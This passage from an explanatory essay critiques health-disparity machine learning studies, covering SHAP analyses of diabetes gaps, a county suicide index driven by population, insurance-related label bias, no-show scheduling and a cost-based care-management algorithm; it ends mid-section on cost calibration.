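The mammography study aimed both to explain a disparity and to direct help. Two other studies, which both rely on SHAP values, each pursue one of these aims. One tries to explain why type 2 diabetes is more common among Black and Hispanic Americans than among white Americans, and the other ranks US counties by their vulnerability to suicide. The diabetes study offers useful leads but lacks the causal assumptions that an explanation needs. The suicide index ranks counties mostly by population size.

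### Dividing up the diabetes gap

*Explainable machine learning for health disparities* (Kambara, Chukka and colleagues, 2025) used data on 198,950 volunteers in All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health. Medical records showed type 2 diabetes in 20.7% of white, 27.6% of Hispanic and 31.7% of Black participants. The researchers trained three kinds of tree model to predict who had the diagnosis. The 22 predictors included age, waist size, cholesterol, family history, smoking, income and education, but not insurance status. The researchers left out blood sugar because doctors use it to diagnose diabetes.

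They also left out race and ethnicity, and used them only after training, to group people and average each predictor's SHAP values within each group. Because SHAP values are additive, a group's averages add up to the difference between its average predicted risk and the overall average.

The main results come from a random forest, which needed complete records. Only 44,056 participants had them, and they were more likely to have diabetes than the full cohort. The table shows by how many percentage points four of the predictors raised or lowered each group's predicted risk.

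| | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.2 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Education | −0.7 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Waist size | −0.9 | −0.4 | +2.2 |
| Haemoglobin | −0.4 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Predicted risk | 29.9% | 38.7% | 41.5% |

The gap in predicted risk between Black and white participants is 11.6 points. Income accounts for 3.8 points (2.6 plus 1.2), waist size for 3.1, education for 2.2 and haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, for 1.9. The gap between Hispanic and white participants is 8.8 points. Income accounts for 3.5 of these and education for 2.6. Kambara and colleagues name triglycerides, a type of blood fat, as the third main factor for Hispanic participants.

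Waist size and age had the largest absolute SHAP values in every group, so an ordinary importance chart would have given a different answer. But each group contains both old and young people, whose positive and negative values largely cancel out in the group's average. As a result, a predictor can matter a great deal for who has diabetes and still account for little of the gap between groups.

### Leads and causes

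These results are useful for generating hypotheses. Waist size accounts for much of the Black–white gap and very little of the Hispanic–white gap, so a programme that reduced waist size might narrow the first but not the second. A trial could test that. Tree models can also find thresholds and combinations of factors that a researcher would not have thought to include in a regression. Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018) write in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* that even simple statistics on health gaps generate hypotheses and help set funding priorities, but cannot show why the gaps exist.

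Further analysis can change which predictors look important. Yang and Vanness (2026), in *Predicting changes in U.S. county health*, trained a model to predict changes in premature mortality in 2,509 counties. Apart from earlier mortality, the most important predictors were obesity, college attendance and physical inactivity. When the researchers then ran a conventional regression, college attendance was the only one of these three that had a statistically significant association with the outcome. The trend in child poverty, which had ranked fairly low in the model, also had a significant association. They treat the study as exploratory and do not claim that any of these factors is a cause.

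*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, cautions that a tool for explaining predictions does not identify what to change to alter an outcome. Dillon and LaRiviere wrote it with colleagues including Scott Lundberg, who introduced SHAP with Lee. Kambara and colleagues cite the article and acknowledge that their SHAP values may reflect mere correlations, yet they also suggest that high haemoglobin may protect against diabetes. Their model predicts who already has diabetes, so the consequences of the disease can be as useful to it as the causes. Diabetes often damages the kidneys, and damaged kidneys lower haemoglobin. If that explains the association, raising people's haemoglobin would not prevent any diabetes.

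The label may also distort the results. If poor people with diabetes are less likely to be diagnosed, the model understates the role of income.

### Why the race coefficient shrinks

Income is a more plausible cause of diabetes than haemoglobin, but its relationship to race complicates any explanation. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, advises researchers to adjust for confounders, which affect both the supposed cause and the outcome, but generally not for mediators, which are steps on the path from one to the other. Income does not determine race, but race affects income through schooling, hiring and inherited wealth, so income is a mediator. Insurance is often another, since many low-paid jobs come without it. Adjusting for either removes the part of race's effect that passes through it.

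Suppose a town has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white adults, and 60% of the Black adults and 20% of the white adults have low incomes. The table shows the percentage with diabetes.

| | Low income | Higher income | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black adults | 35% | 20% | 29% |
| White adults | 30% | 15% | 18% |

A regression on race alone gives a coefficient of 11 points (29 − 18). Adding income makes the regression compare Black and white adults with similar incomes, and the coefficient falls to 5 points. The 6-point drop equals the 15-point effect of low income multiplied by the 40-point difference between the two groups' shares of people with low incomes. As VanderWeele (2016) explains, researchers usually call the drop the indirect effect and the remainder the direct effect. The disparity is still 11 points, because the town still has 290 Black adults and 180 white adults with diabetes. An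 analyst who reported only the 5 points would leave out more than half of the gap.

Both numbers can be useful. *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) discusses when a race coefficient adjusted for early-life socioeconomic status corresponds to the inequality that would remain if the groups' socioeconomic circumstances were equal. In the example, if only 20% of Black adults had low incomes, the diabetes rate among all Black adults would be 23% and the gap would be 5 points. This interpretation doesn't require imagining a change in a person's race, which many researchers consider too vague to count as an intervention. But it assumes that low income causes the 15-point difference. If childhood illness leads to both low income and diabetes, raising incomes would help less than the regression implies.

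The remaining 5 points are not a measure of biology, because adjusting for income leaves some economic differences in the race coefficient. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues point out that Black families have only a fraction of the wealth of white families with the same income, and that the same number of years at school can mean a worse education. They also describe research on new mothers in California in which the size of a racial gap, and whether it was statistically significant, depended on how the researchers measured income or education. Many researchers do not explain why they adjust. Of 836 studies that the *American Journal of Epidemiology* published from 2013 to 2016, 62% adjusted for race or socioeconomic position, and only a third of those gave a reason.

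### What a model without race leaves out

The diabetes model had no race field, so it could not produce a race coefficient and had to divide the whole predicted gap among its 22 predictors. In the invented town, a model that used only income would compare the 800 low-income adults, 34% of whom have diabetes, with the other 1,200, 17% of whom do. Most of the low-income adults are Black, so the model's income effect includes some of the direct effect of race and rises from 15 points to 17. Income then accounts for 6.8 points of the racial gap instead of 6. The remaining 4.2 points do not appear in the predictions, which are too low for Black adults and too high for white adults.

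With 22 predictors, this can happen in many more ways. Haemoglobin averaged 123 grams per litre among Black participants in All of Us and 132 among white participants, so a model can use it partly as a proxy for race. The model then attributes to haemoglobin the effects of other things that raise Black people's risk.

A gap can also arise because the same circumstances affect two groups differently. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that SHAP values describe a single model. They are not designed to separate these differences in effect from differences in the circumstances themselves. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method from labour economics, is designed to do this. It fits a separate regression to each group and calculates how much of the gap comes from differences in the predictors, using one group's regression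 as the reference.

The choice of reference group can matter a lot. If low income raised the risk of diabetes by 15 percentage points among white adults but only 5 among Black adults, the difference in incomes would account for 6 points of the gap with white adults as the reference and 2 with Black adults. Quintero and colleagues found that the choice can even change the sign of the estimate. Among intensive-care patients with moderately fast heart rates, the hospital death rate was 3.5 points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference and −0.7 with men, though the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

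The researchers repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. Part of the decomposition changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a modern neural network, although most of these reversals were not statistically significant. More powerful models did not solve the problem, and the researchers recommend always reporting both references. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes another approach, which divides a disparity among causal paths, such as race to income to diabetes, instead of among predictors. Analysts must first decide which paths exist, and they usually cannot do so from the data alone.

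### A suicide index for counties

Kumar, Sznajder and Kumara (2022) wanted to help governments direct suicide prevention to the counties that need it most. In *Machine learning based suicide prediction and development of suicide vulnerability index*, they trained a tree model on data from 3,140 counties for 2010 to 2019. Its 17 predictors included population, racial make-up, income, poverty, crime, opioid prescriptions and the percentage of residents without insurance. The five most important by SHAP value were total population, the Black share of the population, the white share, median age and the female share. A larger population, a larger white share and a higher median age raised the prediction, while larger Black and female shares lowered it.

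To build the index, the researchers gave each county a percentile rank on each of these five predictors, reversed the ranks for the Black and female shares, and averaged the five ranks with weights based on the size of the SHAP values. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means greater vulnerability. If two counties differ only in the share of residents who are Black, the one with the larger share gets the lower score and so has a weaker case for receiving help.

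The direction of the race effect agrees with national death records. The South Dakota Department of Health's *Suicide Surveillance Report* (2025) gives annual rates of 16.5 suicides per 100,000 white people and 8.2 per 100,000 Black people for 2019 to 2023. But American Indians and Alaska Natives had the highest rate of any group in 2022, at 27.1 per 100,000 (Cammack, Stevens and colleagues, 2024, in the CDC's *Vital Signs*). Kumar and colleagues grouped them with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as "other races", which was not among the top five predictors. A mostly American Indian county has a small white share, which lowers its score.

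Todd County, South Dakota, which lies within the Rosebud Indian Reservation, scores 0.05, the lowest of the counties the researchers list. Its suicide rate from 2015 to 2024 was 61.3 per 100,000, about four times the national rate. No South Dakota county with enough deaths for a stable figure had a higher rate, according to the state's Department of Health. Orange County, California, scores 0.90, one of the highest, and had about 10 suicides per 100,000.

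### What the R² of 0.98 measured

The model's R² of 0.98 probably describes how well it predicts the number of suicides in a county, not the rate. Kumar and colleagues use both terms, but they define the label as "suicides", and population was the strongest predictor. At the national rate, a county of 10,000 people would have one or two suicides a year and a county of 10 million about 1,400, so multiplying each county's population by the national rate would predict much of the variation in numbers. Yearly rates are far harder to predict, because a small county that averages six suicides a year can have four one year and eight the next by chance. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing but do not say whether they calculated the 0.98 on it.

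Many of the labels may also be missing, because the counts came from CDC WONDER, a public database that withholds any count below 10 (Quick, 2019, *Estimating County-Level Mortality Rates Using Highly Censored Data From CDC WONDER*). Todd County has roughly 10,000 residents, so its rate corresponds to about six deaths a year, and the database would withhold its yearly figures. Kumar and colleagues do not explain how they filled such gaps. Their total for the decade is 365,286 suicides, but there were 275,012 from 2014 to 2019. That leaves about 22,600 a year for 2010 to 2013, roughly half the number in 2014. If the researchers treated withheld counts as zero, they trained the model to predict no suicides in small counties.

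Population also has most of the weight in the index. Santa Clara County, California, scores 0.90 overall, with a rank of 0.99 on population and no more than 0.50 on any of the other four predictors. A weighted average of these ranks can reach 0.90 only if population has at least about 80% of the weight.

As one check on the index, the researchers looked at the ten most populous counties and found that all had high scores, which is almost inevitable for an index that consists mostly of population. According to their figures, eight of the ten had fewer than 12 suicides per 100,000 a year, while the national rate was between 13.5 and 14.8 from 2014 to 2019. Kings County, New York (Brooklyn), had a rate of about 5 and scored 0.86.

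### What a ranking needs

For some decisions the number of deaths is the right measure. Los Angeles County had an average of 834 suicides a year and needs more counsellors than Todd County. A health department can count deaths from death records without a model, but it needs reliable rates to find where residents are at greatest risk. *Modeling County Firearm Suicide Mortality Rates Using Bayesian Spatial Smoothing Methods* (2024) describes how statisticians can steady the rates of small counties by combining years or borrowing information from neighbouring counties. Death records also contain errors, and Cammack and colleagues warn that they may undercount deaths among American Indian and Hispanic people.

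A ranking of places by risk could use racial make-up as a predictor without explaining why rates differ. But using the ranking to decide where to act requires evidence of how well the action works in each place. Suppose a suicide prevention programme costs the same per resident everywhere, but prevents 5% of suicides in a county with 30 per 100,000 residents and 20% in a county with 15 per 100,000. It would prevent 1.5 deaths per 100,000 in the first county and 3 in the second, so the same spending per resident would prevent twice as many deaths in the lower-risk county.

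*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examined whether to help those at highest risk or those who would benefit most. Targeting by risk usually did better than choosing at random. Targeting by benefit did better still when the estimates of benefit were accurate, unless policymakers had a very strong preference for helping people at high risk. Real datasets often contained too little information to estimate benefits well, which helps explain why governments rank by risk. When they do, errors in measuring risk send help to the wrong people.

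Insurance could be a more useful focus for suicide prevention than the five predictors in the suicide index, which no prevention programme could change. The index leaves out the uninsured rate because it was not among the five most important predictors. Cammack and colleagues found a suicide rate of 13.0 per 100,000 in the third of counties with the highest insurance coverage and 16.4 in the third with the lowest. Among American Indians and Alaska Natives, the rate in the best-insured counties was about half that in the worst-insured, but among Black people there was almost no difference. These county comparisons do not prove that insurance prevents suicide, but researchers could test whether it does by tracking suicide rates when a state extends coverage.

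## Insurance status and unmet need in models of health service use

Hospitals and clinics usually know each patient's insurance status. It is one of the few social facts that American medical records hold in a standard field, according to Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*. Models that predict how much care people will use are trained on recorded visits, and people who cannot pay make fewer visits than they need, so a model can predict use correctly and still badly understate need.

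### Recorded visits and needed visits

Suppose a town has equal numbers of insured and uninsured people who are equally ill, and everyone needs four doctor's visits a year. Insured people make all four, but uninsured people make two because they have to pay the full price.

| Visits per person | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 4 | 4 |
| Recorded | 4 | 2 |
| Predicted by a model with insurance | 4 | 2 |
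| Predicted by a model without insurance or any proxy for it | 3 | 3 |

The model with insurance status matches the records exactly, predicting four visits for an insured person and two for an uninsured person. The model without it predicts the average of three visits for everyone. This brings the predictions no closer to total need, because both models predict six visits for one insured and one uninsured person, who need eight. In real data, proxies for insurance, such as occupation or address, would probably move the second model's predictions back towards four and two.

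Neither model predicts four visits for everyone, because the label for uninsured people is two visits when they need four. Testing the models against the same kind of records would not reveal this error, as with the hospital's readmission model. A model that correctly predicted a need of four visits would appear to be wrong by two for every uninsured person.

Analysts therefore have to change the label or choose more carefully whose labels to use. They could ask people what care they went without, or ask doctors to judge how many visits each patient's illnesses require. A cheaper method is to train the model only on people who got the care they needed and apply it to everyone. In the town, the model would be trained on the insured and would predict four visits for all. This works only if people who got enough care are otherwise similar to people who did not, after accounting for the predictors.

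### A correction tried in India

*Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017–18 national survey of people aged 45 and over and kept the 55,698 respondents with complete answers. The 76 predictors included illnesses, symptoms, self-rated health, region, household spending and caste. The study does not list insurance among them, so household spending is its closest measure of ability to pay.

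The researchers counted people as having unmet need if they reported no visit to any health professional and gave a reason other than not having been sick. By this definition, 4,421 people, or 7.9% of the sample, had unmet need. The share was 12.0% in the poorest fifth and 5.6% in the richest. It was 14.1% among Scheduled Castes, an official category for some of India's most disadvantaged communities, and 6.2% among people outside the disadvantaged categories.

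Lee and colleagues then trained one model on the whole sample and another on the 51,277 people without unmet need. Both models used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Predictions for individuals were rough, with the first model typically off by 3.4 outpatient visits a year when the average respondent made only 2.5.

Applied to the whole sample, the second model predicted 8.9% more outpatient visits and 9.6% more hospital admissions than the first. The increases were larger for poorer people, at 11.4% for visits and 28.2% for admissions. Scaled up to India's 318 million people aged 45 and over, the difference was worth about 391 million international dollars a year in outpatient care and 88 million in hospital care. (International dollars adjust for differences in prices between countries.)

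The SHAP rankings changed less. Self-rated health was the most influential predictor in both models. The unmet-need field was prominent in the first model and necessarily absent from the second. In the second model, high blood pressure became slightly more important for outpatient visits, and chronic lung disease entered the top ten predictors for admissions. Higher household spending raised predicted outpatient visits in both models. The second model therefore still predicted fewer visits for a poor person than for a richer person with the same illnesses, as one would expect if its labels still understated the needs of the poor.

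### How much of the need it recovered

The people the researchers left out had, by definition, made no visits, so the total stayed at about 137,300 outpatient visits. Leaving them out raised the average only because the same visits were divided among fewer people. The table compares this effect with the rise in predicted visits.

| | Share with unmet need | Rise in average visits from leaving them out | Rise in predicted visits |
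|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.9% | 8.6% | 8.9% |
| Poorer two fifths | 10.4% | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| Richer three fifths | 6.3% | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| Disadvantaged castes and tribes | 8.6% | 9.4% | 10.1% |
| Everyone else | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.1% |

The two rises are nearly the same in every group, so the outpatient result adds little to what simple arithmetic on the survey data would show. It amounts to assuming that people with unmet need would have used about as much care as everyone else. That estimate is probably too low, because they had all been sick and the comparison group includes people who had not.

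The definition also misses anyone who got some care but not enough, so the correction works only where people without enough care get none. In the invented town, every uninsured person made two visits, so the researchers would have classed them all as having their needs met. They would then have trained the second model on the same people as the first, and it would still have predicted two visits.

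The Indian data suggest that partial care is common. Before the correction, people in the richest fifth made 1.16 more outpatient visits a year than people in the poorest fifth. Among those without recorded unmet need, the gap was still 1.09. Scheduled Caste respondents without recorded unmet need made 1.3 visits, compared with 3.0 for people outside the disadvantaged categories. Better health is unlikely to be the main reason for this difference, because many Scheduled Caste communities are poor.

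The 28% rise in admissions among poorer people is too large to come from the averages alone and may mostly reflect poor fit. Poorer people without unmet need averaged 0.063 admissions a year, but the second model predicted 0.081 for all poorer people. For need to explain the difference, those with unmet need would have to require about 0.23 admissions each, more than three times the rate of the others. The model also predicted fewer admissions for richer people than they had, so it seems to have understated the difference between rich and poor. Admissions are hard to predict because 93% of respondents had none.

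Another problem was that the first model used the unmet-need field as a predictor. This field partly reveals the outcome, because anyone with unmet need had made no visits. When Lee and colleagues removed it, the difference between the models fell to 6.3% for outpatient visits and 6.9% for admissions.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the second model to be more accurate or fairer. Nobody recorded how many visits people with unmet need should have had, so the predictions cannot be tested. The study is useful evidence that unmet need is more common among poor and low-caste people, and that models trained on visits will underestimate it. Its estimates of the shortfall are best read as a rough minimum for outpatient care.

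### Influence without accuracy in neck surgery

Mittal, Jain and colleagues (2026) found a different limit to what social data can do in their American study, *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery*. They studied 1,015 patients who had an operation to relieve pressure on the spinal cord and fuse bones in the neck. They wanted to predict who would return to hospital within 90 days and how much care each patient would use, counted as the sum of 18 items such as clinic visits, scans and emergency visits.

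The researchers trained models on 88 clinical variables. They then added five scores for the social vulnerability of the patient's census tract: an overall score and one each for socioeconomic status, household characteristics, minority population, and housing and transport. They compared the two sets of models on the same 50 random splits of the data.

The measure of accuracy for readmission was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random patient who was readmitted above a random patient who was not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best clinical model had an AUC of 0.646, and the best model with vulnerability scores had 0.635. The typical error in predicting service use was 4.80 items without the vulnerability scores and 4.84 with them. Yet the SHAP charts ranked the socioeconomic score among the top predictors of readmission, and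 three of the other vulnerability scores among the top predictors of service use.

These results are compatible because a SHAP value does not show whether a predictor makes predictions more accurate. Suppose every patient has a 15% chance of readmission, but by luck, patients from poor tracts were readmitted slightly more often in the training data. The model might then predict 18% for poor tracts and 12% for the others. Tract poverty would have a SHAP value of plus or minus 3 percentage points for every patient and would rank highest among the predictors, but each prediction would be 3 points away from the true risk of 15%.

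A chance result like this is likely with 93 predictors and only 157 readmissions. Average vulnerability scores were almost identical for patients who were readmitted and those who were not. Mittal and colleagues also suggest that the clinical variables already captured much of what the scores could add, for example by recording illnesses that poverty contributes to. They do not conclude that social conditions are irrelevant to recovery.

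Like the town's visit records, the service-use label misses care that patients needed but didn't get. A patient who skips physiotherapy and a follow-up scan because of the cost gets a lower score than one who attends both. If poverty makes some patients sicker and keeps others away from care, its effects on service use can cancel out. A poverty measure then adds little to a prediction of use, even though poverty affects both need and access.

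Other evidence suggests that area data rarely improve predictions for individuals. Yang and colleagues linked intensive-care patients in Boston to social data on their counties. They found that the county data did not improve predictions for patients in general, but made them fairer or better calibrated for some groups. They note that studies using social data on the patients themselves usually report better predictions.

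Those gains can still be tiny when the outcome depends little on access to care. In *Assessing Social Determinants-Related Performance Bias of Machine Learning Models*, Liu and Luo (2021) predicted which intensive-care patients would develop too much chloride in the blood, often a result of intravenous fluids. Adding a few personal characteristics, including race, sex and insurance type, to 30 clinical variables raised the AUC of their best model from 0.793 to 0.798. Insurance could add little to the prediction because a laboratory test determines the outcome for every patient, regardless of ability to pay.

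### Missed appointments and overbooking

Insurance is more closely associated with missed appointments. *Personal, health system, and geosocial disparities in appointment nonadherence*, a study of family clinics in Pennsylvania, compared patients of similar age, ethnicity and other characteristics. The odds of missing an appointment were 1.64 times as high for patients on Medicaid as for commercially insured patients, and 1.32 times as high for uninsured patients. If 10% of commercially insured patients missed an appointment, about 15% of Medicaid patients and 13% of uninsured patients would miss one. Patients from ethnic minorities also missed more appointments than white patients.

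The label in a missed-appointment model is mostly accurate, because a clinic knows who did not come. The records don't include the reason, which may be a cancelled bus, a shift the patient could not swap or fear of the bill. A model can therefore predict missed appointments correctly while the clinic responds in a way that makes access worse.

Many clinics overbook, giving two patients the same slot because they expect that one will not come. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains how scheduling software does this. A model first predicts each patient's chance of coming. A second program then looks for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

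They describe a session with five patients and four half-hour slots. The table adds invented probabilities of coming and calculates each patient's average wait.

| Time | Patient | Chance of coming | Average wait for a patient who comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | 90% | 0 minutes |
| 9:30 | B and C | 60% each | 9 minutes each |
| 10:00 | D | 60% | 11 minutes |
| 10:30 | E | 90% | 6 minutes |

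If B and C both come, one of them waits half an hour and so does D. E waits only if B, C and D all come. The program puts B and C together because they will both come only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), whereas A and E would both come 81% of the time. It puts D next because D may not come, which would give the doctor time to catch up.

This schedule is efficient, but the three patients least likely to come wait longest when they do. If these three are Black and the other two are not, Black patients wait about 10 minutes on average and the others about 3. Predictors such as insurance type and past missed appointments are enough to produce this result, even without data on race.

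In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, first posted in 2019, Samorani, Harris and colleagues used data from a large specialty clinic and found that Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients under the standard scheduling method.

### Changing the schedule's objective

Samorani and colleagues tested several remedies. Shanklin and colleagues summarise the results, with the loss of schedule quality measured against the standard method.

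| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 30% | none |
| Same predicted chance for everyone | none | 14% |
| No socioeconomic predictors | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | not statistically significant | 1% |

If every patient is given the same predicted chance of attending, the disparity disappears, but the clinic can no longer tell which patients are safe to double-book. If predictors such as postcode, marital status and employment are removed instead, the clinic keeps some of that ability, but a 10% disparity remains because a patient's record of missed appointments is correlated with race.

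The other two remedies keep the original predictions and change what the scheduling program minimises. The race-unaware objective minimises the wait of the individual patients who would wait longest. The race-aware objective minimises the wait of the racial group that would wait longest, instead of the total wait of all patients. This applies the independence criterion to waiting times. The race-aware objective probably sacrifices so little efficiency because many schedules are almost equally efficient, and the program can select one that treats the groups alike.

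This is a strong argument against assuming that the race-unaware method is always fairer. However, the results come from simulations and one clinic's data, and none of the studies that Flagel (2026) tabulates in *Prediction without intervention* tried race-aware scheduling on real patients. The method also equalises waits only between racial groups, so uninsured patients of every race could still get the shared slots unless the clinic added insurance groups to the objective.

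Epic, a large supplier of medical-record software, sold a model that predicted missed appointments using inputs that included ethnicity, body mass index and financial class, a category based on how a patient pays. According to *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, rebuilt the model without personal characteristics, then realised that past missed appointments could still reflect a patient's inability to take time off work. They decided to use the predictions only to help patients attend. Missed appointments in 12 clinics fell by 9% from the year before, but there was no comparison group to rule out other causes.

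No-show predictions can also be poor. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of Epic's model on 92,457 patients in Texas. The clinics serve many people who cannot pay, and 43% of the patients paid for themselves or relied on charity care. The model's AUC was only 0.58, although more than 142 health care organisations use it. It also overestimated how likely patients with high scores were to miss appointments, so a clinic that double-booked them would have had both patients turn up more often than it expected.

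Among Black patients, the model predicted 14% fewer missed appointments than occurred. With overbooking, this error would tend to put fewer Black patients in shared slots. If the clinic instead telephoned patients with high scores, the same error would leave some Black patients without a call.

### Calling patients instead

The best evidence that predictions can narrow a racial gap comes from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland that treats many patients on low incomes. Staff phoned a random selection of patients whom a model gave at least a 15% chance of missing an appointment. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) reports that the model did not use race as a predictor and that callers offered transport or a remote appointment to patients who mentioned difficulties.

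Flagel reports that patients assigned to get a call missed 33% of appointments, compared with 36% for the others. Among Black patients, the figures were 36% and 42%. Calls helped Black patients more than average, although the model did not specifically target them. The university's announcement describes a 36% reduction for Black patients, but a fall from 42% to 36% is a 14% reduction.

Flagel also cites a review in which calling high-risk patients typically cut missed appointments by 39% across three randomised trials. In one trial, assigning staff to guide patients through their care cut them by 45%. But no study in that review compared calling high-risk patients with calling everyone, or with calling the same number of randomly chosen patients, so the benefit may come more from the calls than from the predictions.

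Phone calls do not always reduce missed appointments. In *From prediction to practice*, hospital staff called 274 patients who were likely to miss an MRI scan. These patients missed 21.9% of scans, compared with 22.0% for similar patients who got no call. Only 58% of those called answered. They missed fewer scans than those who did not answer, but people who answer may be more likely to attend anyway.

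Staff may also lack time to call patients. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts missed appointments in nine outpatient services in England. The supplier had removed sex and ethnicity from the predictors. Services called between 3% and 39% of eligible patients. Missed appointments fell significantly in three services, all of which were also trying other ways to improve attendance.

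Reminders also cannot solve a lack of transport or a long wait for an appointment. *Nudging New York*, a study of community clinics, found that reminders had little effect and that the strongest predictors of missed appointments were features of the clinic, such as the assigned doctor and how far ahead the patient had to book. Seattle Children's hospital investigated a lung clinic where patients missed 11.2% of appointments overall and Black patients missed 19.4%. The hospital shifted the project's focus from attendance to the barriers families faced, and missed appointments fell by 4%, according to the Children's Hospital Association's *Reducing Missed Appointments by Addressing Social Needs* (2024).

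### When a clinic should use insurance status

Insurance status is a sound predictor when a clinic uses it to find people who face a barrier and then lowers that barrier. The clinic could offer patients with a high predicted risk a free ride, a telephone appointment or help with applying for Medicaid. If the prediction is wrong, the clinic has wasted a call. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, a study of joint-replacement patients, recommends using predictions this way, with safeguards against using the scores to restrict appointments. A clinic can also offer enrolment advice without a model, to everyone whose record shows no insurance.

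Using the same prediction to double-book patients further reduces access for those who already have poor access. Most patients with high scores keep their appointments. At MetroHealth, 64% of high-risk patients did so even without a call. If MetroHealth had double-booked them, they would have risked a longer wait because other people with similar records had missed appointments. A patient who loses an hour's pay in a waiting room may not return, and the next missed appointment raises that patient's predicted risk again.

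Forecasts of service use can have a similar effect. In the invented town, a clinic planning next month's nurse staffing should expect two visits a year from each uninsured person, because that is how many they will make. But if the state extended Medicaid to them, they would start to make four, and a forecast based on the old records would miss half of their visits. If a health authority instead set the clinic's budget by predicted visits, it would pay for only two per uninsured person. The clinic could not offer more, so the following year's records would again show two.

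## A care-management algorithm that used cost to stand for need

Hospitals and insurers also use forecasts of spending to choose which patients get extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for both groups, but the hospital used the predictions to find the patients with the greatest health needs.

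The paper does not name the algorithm. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identifies it as a product of Optum, a large health services company, and reports that health systems use it for 100 million people. Tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

### How the score selected patients

High-risk care management programmes are for people with complex health needs, often several chronic illnesses. They provide a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. They aim to prevent the crises that put people in hospital, which would also save money. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited.

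The large academic hospital in the study scored its patients during each enrolment period. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors information from medical records and insurance claims, and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims. Its predictors included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers excluded race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Insurance type can improve a forecast of spending even when it provides no information about illness, because private insurers usually pay more than Medicare for the same treatment.

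The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients reported their own race, and the researchers counted as white only those who reported no other race or ethnicity. Each patient had one observation per year, for a total of 11,929 observations of Black patients and 88,080 of white patients. All the patients had insurance, 71% through a commercial plan and 29% through Medicare, so care missed for lack of insurance cannot explain the results.

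### Health at equal scores

Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 1.2, but their average scores were nearly the same, at the 52nd and 50th percentiles. Anyone who compared only the two groups' average scores would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients who had the same score, using medical records from the year that the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which measure how severe an illness is, indicated that Black patients at any given score also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar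 over recent months, was 0.6 points higher. Earlier research links differences of these sizes to death rates 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively.

The programme could have distorted this comparison by improving the health of the high scorers who joined it. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

They then simulated a selection without the disparity. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, they replaced a white patient above it with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the next two patients to be swapped were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

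These percentages are the Black share of the top 3% of the sample, not the share of Black patients who get help. The top 3% is about 3,000 observations, so the number from Black patients would rise from about 530 to about 1,400. That is an increase from 4.5% to 11.7% of all observations of Black patients, while the figure for white patients would fall from 2.8% to 1.8%.

The simulation probably overstates how many Black patients a better algorithm would select, because it added only Black patients. Some white patients below the threshold must also have been sicker than some patients above it, and ranking everyone by illness would have admitted them too. The 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of the size of the disparity.

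### Cost at equal scores and at equal health

In the second comparison, of spending, Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore close to calibrated for cost in both groups, and a developer who tested it against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have had no reason to suspect bias.

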